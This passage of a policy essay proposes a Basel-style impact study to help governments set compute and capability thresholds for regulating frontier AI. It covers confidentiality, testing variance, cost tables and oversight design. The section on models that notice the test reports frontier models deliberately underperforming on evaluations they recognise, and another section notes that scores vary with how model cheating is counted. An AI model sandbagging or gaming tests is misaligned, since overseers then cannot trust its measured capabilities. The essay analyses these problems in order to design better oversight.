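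The institutes would also need to keep the returns from leaking. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which restricts information to selected people inside the organisation. The policy is mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems.

#### Institutes that cannot insist

Many AI institutes cannot demand the data they need, as bank supervisors usually can. Mehta notes that in the United States, neither the Center for AI Standards and Innovation nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that companies grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. The voluntary White House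 accord doesn't change this. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it doesn't even oblige companies to publish their audit results.

The Basel studies are voluntary too, and METR, which has no legal power, persuaded four of the largest developers to cooperate. A developer also has a stronger reason to take part than most banks. One ordinary bank among 150 hardly affects the result, but if T stays out, the officials will never see that a compute threshold misses a model like T's. The secretariat could add some pressure by naming every developer that declined or withdrew. Nguyen and colleagues suggest one multi-year agreement covering both a company's funding for an oversight body and that body's access to models, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either.

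#### A reason to report too little

A developer that tells a government about a powerful model risks having that model restricted. According to Thomas, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and informal negotiations between the two sides later got the restrictions lifted. A developer that remembers this has a motive to understate its model's capabilities, whereas a bank faces no such penalty for the figures it submits to an impact study.

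Mehta treats state misuse of the reports as a serious risk, since a government could use them for surveillance or to punish companies it disliked. The paper recommends a law that limits what officials may do with the data, with penalties for violations, and a reporting form that leaves out the models themselves and users' data. These limits would help, but they can't completely remove developers' motive to understate what their models can do. Developers know that if an institute finds that a model can break into power stations, its government will act on the finding despite any promises made on the form. The institutes should therefore test the models themselves and not rely on reported scores.

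#### Two rival countries

Leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and many plans do not explain how the two countries would cooperate. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model, wherever it was built. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he does not explain how a body based in the United States would make Chinese developers submit their models. Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test an American model's hacking abilities, and that Congress would be right to refuse.

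The national channel avoids some of this conflict, because each government tests only its own companies and no model crosses a border. Thomas describes a similar long-run arrangement in Google's policy paper, where each country tests its own developers and recognises the others' approvals. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* considers three groups of countries: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, the signatories plus China, and a globally inclusive group. An impact study could begin with the first group and invite China to fill in the same form and run the same tests in parallel. Neither side would have to trust the other's returns at that stage, but a threshold based on the first group alone might fit Chinese models badly.

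### A test that means the same everywhere

A common test would make it possible to compare AI models, as shared test portfolios do for banks' risk models. Banks have the advantage of an agreed unit, since a risk weight of 40% means the same in Tokyo as in Paris. A bank's accounts also have to balance, so a false entry in one place tends to cause a mismatch in another. Mehta observes that AI capability has no such accounting identity for an auditor to check.

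Results can vary widely on METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures. It estimates how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, it would cover the model under one scoring rule but not the other.

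The institutes could reduce this problem by agreeing on the scoring rules beforehand and calculating the results under more than one rule. Suppose T's model solves 58% of the tasks if solutions found by cheating count, and 46% if they do not. The 50% capability threshold would then cover T only if those solutions count. The officials would learn that they have to settle the scoring rule before they can sensibly argue about whether 50% is the right threshold.

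Scores also vary by chance. If the test has 100 independent tasks, the margin of error for T's 58% is about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the true figure could be below 50%. With 400 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, which is enough to place T above the threshold. It would take about 2,400 tasks to show with the same confidence that R, at 48%, is below it. A threshold near several developers' scores therefore requires more testing to enforce than one in a gap between them, and the study would show where the gaps are.

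Nguyen and colleagues go further and say that frontier assessment has no settled science. They complain that developers' tests become too easy, that results carry unreported uncertainty, and that a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. They propose that AI companies pay for common testing tools, but that only funders outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. An impact study would need the same division, because developers could otherwise influence the definitions as well as the results.

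#### Models that notice the test

Mehta cites experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised. Banks that shrink their balance sheets at year-end also look different on the day they are measured, but their managers decide to do this. An AI developer could cooperate fully with the institute and still submit a score that is too low because its model underperformed.

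This makes low scores weaker evidence than high ones. P's 72% shows that its model can solve those tasks, but U's model may be able to do better than 22%. A capability threshold will therefore tend to miss capable models more often than it wrongly catches weaker ones.

Testers can do better with deeper access. In its pilot, METR could read the models' reasoning, which may reveal that a model is treating a task as a possible test. Mehta's proposal includes a measure of how thoroughly outsiders have tested a model, with each hour weighted by the tester's independence and access. In the paper's provisional weights, full access to a model's internals counts as 1.0 and ordinary outside access as 0.2, so equally independent testers need 500 hours with ordinary access to match 100 hours with full access. The form could report this measure next to each score, so that officials can see how thoroughly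 a model was tested before it got a reassuring result.

The test results could be dangerous. A list of the power-station flaws a model found would be useful to an attacker, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become a top target for spies. They recommend three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of capabilities. In an impact study, the institutes could send the secretariat only the scores and withhold the detailed findings.

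### The trial calculation

The institutes would now apply each candidate to the six returns:

| Candidate | Developers caught | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 (P, Q, R, S) | $155m |
| Capability | 3 (P, Q, T) | $150m |
| Either | 5 (all but U) | $205m |

The compute and capability thresholds cost almost the same but cover different developers. The compute threshold covers S, whose model solves only 35% of the hacking tasks, and misses T, whose model solves 58%. Covering models that meet either threshold would include both developers and cost another $50m a year. The officials could also estimate the effect of raising the compute threshold to 2 × 10²⁶. This would exclude S, save $25m, and still cover every model above 10²⁶ that scored more than 35%.

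Legislators had none of this information when they chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The calculation is simple once the returns exist, and it could help legislators avoid an obvious mistake, such as setting a threshold that misses one of the most capable models.

The cost column is the easiest to distort. Developers estimate it themselves, and nobody can check it against past spending if the duties are new. A single developer can also change the result much more than one bank can change a Basel average. If T claims that its cost would be $100m instead of $50m, the cost of the capability threshold rises by a third, to $200m. The institutes would need to ask what staff, computing time and security work each estimate covers, and compare the answers across developers. With six companies, an outlier is easy to spot, but it is harder to tell whether it is wrong.

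### Six contributors and nowhere to hide

Pooling data protects banks' confidentiality because there are so many banks. If the secretariat adopted the rule that American bank regulators use, it would withhold any total based on fewer than four non-zero observations. The capability threshold covers only three developers, so the secretariat could not publish its total cost. It could publish the other two totals, $155m and $205m.

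But the two groups differ by only one developer, T, so anyone can subtract one total from the other and learn that T's cost is $50m. The secretariat would have to withhold one of the totals, and then the public could not compare the candidates.

Even a total for all six developers can also reveal one company's cost. If the secretariat publishes $220m as the total cost of a threshold low enough to catch everyone, P, Q, R, S and U can pool their figures, which add up to $170m, and work out that the remaining $50m again belongs to T. Banks could do the same, but in a sample of 101 Group 1 banks, 100 would have to pool their figures to work out the last one's. Competition law discourages the five developers from exchanging their costs, so although it makes coordination awkward, it also helps protect T.

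Governments could do the subtraction without colluding. Suppose that S and U are Chinese and the others are American, and that the secretariat publishes the combined training compute of the four models above 10²⁶ operations, which is 13.7 × 10²⁶. The American institute could subtract the 12.5 × 10²⁶ it already knows from P, Q and R to get the exact figure for S, 1.2 × 10²⁶. China would be unlikely to agree to a study that gave its rival this number. Cryptographic addition would not help, because the published total is enough to work out the figure for S.

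Collecting more data from the same companies would not help much either, nor would adding very small developers. If six developers each reported three models, the study would have 18 observations but only six contributors, and any rule about minimum numbers should count companies rather than models.

The secretariat could instead publish broad ranges, such as "$100m to $200m" for the compute threshold and "$200m to $300m" for either condition. It could also publish the number of developers that each candidate threshold covers, even if that number is below four. A strict rule would withhold this count for the capability threshold, although it is one of the study's main results. The count is less sensitive than the costs because the companies above a threshold usually become known once it is law, just as the names of the G-SIBs are public. The officials who choose the threshold could see more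 detail under a duty of secrecy, though each country would have to decide what rival countries may see about its companies.

Outsiders would therefore learn even less than readers of a Basel report do. The study would mostly inform the negotiators, and the public would have to accept much of it without being able to check it.

#### Talking about the form

Developers could break competition law while the study was being prepared, for example if they met to agree on the form and discussed their costs or release dates. In this design, officials write the form and developers comment on it separately, which should largely avoid the problem. Thomas wants Congress to make an explicit exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement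 exempt from competition law. A study that relied on separate returns might not need the exception or the agreement.

### Revising the number before it is old

A Basel round takes almost nine months, which is tolerable because large banks don't change much in that time. But Mehta estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters.

Suppose each developer's largest training run triples in a year. In nine months it would grow by a factor of about 2.3, and T's compute would rise from 0.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.8 × 10²⁶. The officials would read in the report that the compute threshold misses T, when T had already crossed it. The threshold would then catch five developers instead of four, and the main argument for adding a capability condition might have disappeared.

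METR's pilot was faster. The assessment ended in mid-March 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to June, already lists the published findings. The institutes could probably repeat the study every quarter, since it would involve only six developers and a form of a few pages. They could also use the figures for planned models to calculate which models each threshold would cover a year later. These forecasts would often be wrong, but the next round would show by how much.

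Governments could adopt the first threshold provisionally and let developers report against it during an observation period, like the one for the liquidity ratios, before the duties apply. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, Hernández de Cos (2026), by then the General Manager of the BIS, said that regular reviews of reforms are an integral part of policymaking and strengthen accountability. An AI threshold would need its first review much sooner than a bank rule. The most dangerous model might also appear during a long observation period, before the duties began, which was not a risk for the liquidity ratios.

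A threshold could also move with the industry. A rule could cover every model with at least a quarter of the compute of the largest known one. In the example, the threshold would be 1.5 × 10²⁶, which covers P, Q and R, and it would rise without a new law when P trained a bigger model. Mehta favours moving measures partly because companies find it harder to stay just below them. The flaw in a purely relative threshold is that it would still cover only the models near the top if every developer's models became twice as dangerous. Mehta therefore adds fixed triggers, so that a model that reaches a dangerous capability immediately faces tighter controls.

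### How much risk to accept

The returns can show that covering T costs $50m a year, but not whether this is worth paying. Suppose T's model could contribute to an incident that would cost $10bn. The safeguards are worth their cost if they reduce the yearly chance of that incident by at least half a percentage point:

$50m ÷ $10bn = 0.5%

Only the $50m comes from the study. Someone else has to estimate the size of the damage and the reduction in its probability, and people who agree on both estimates may still disagree about how much to pay to avoid a catastrophe.

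The Basel Committee's economists had the same problem with capital, but they could use a record of past banking crises. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. METR, which had access to four developers' internal models, judged a small rogue deployment "plausible" but gave no probability in its summary. A government can't use "plausible" in the calculation, so it would have to choose between the three thresholds with a fairly good estimate of the cost and a poor estimate of the benefit.
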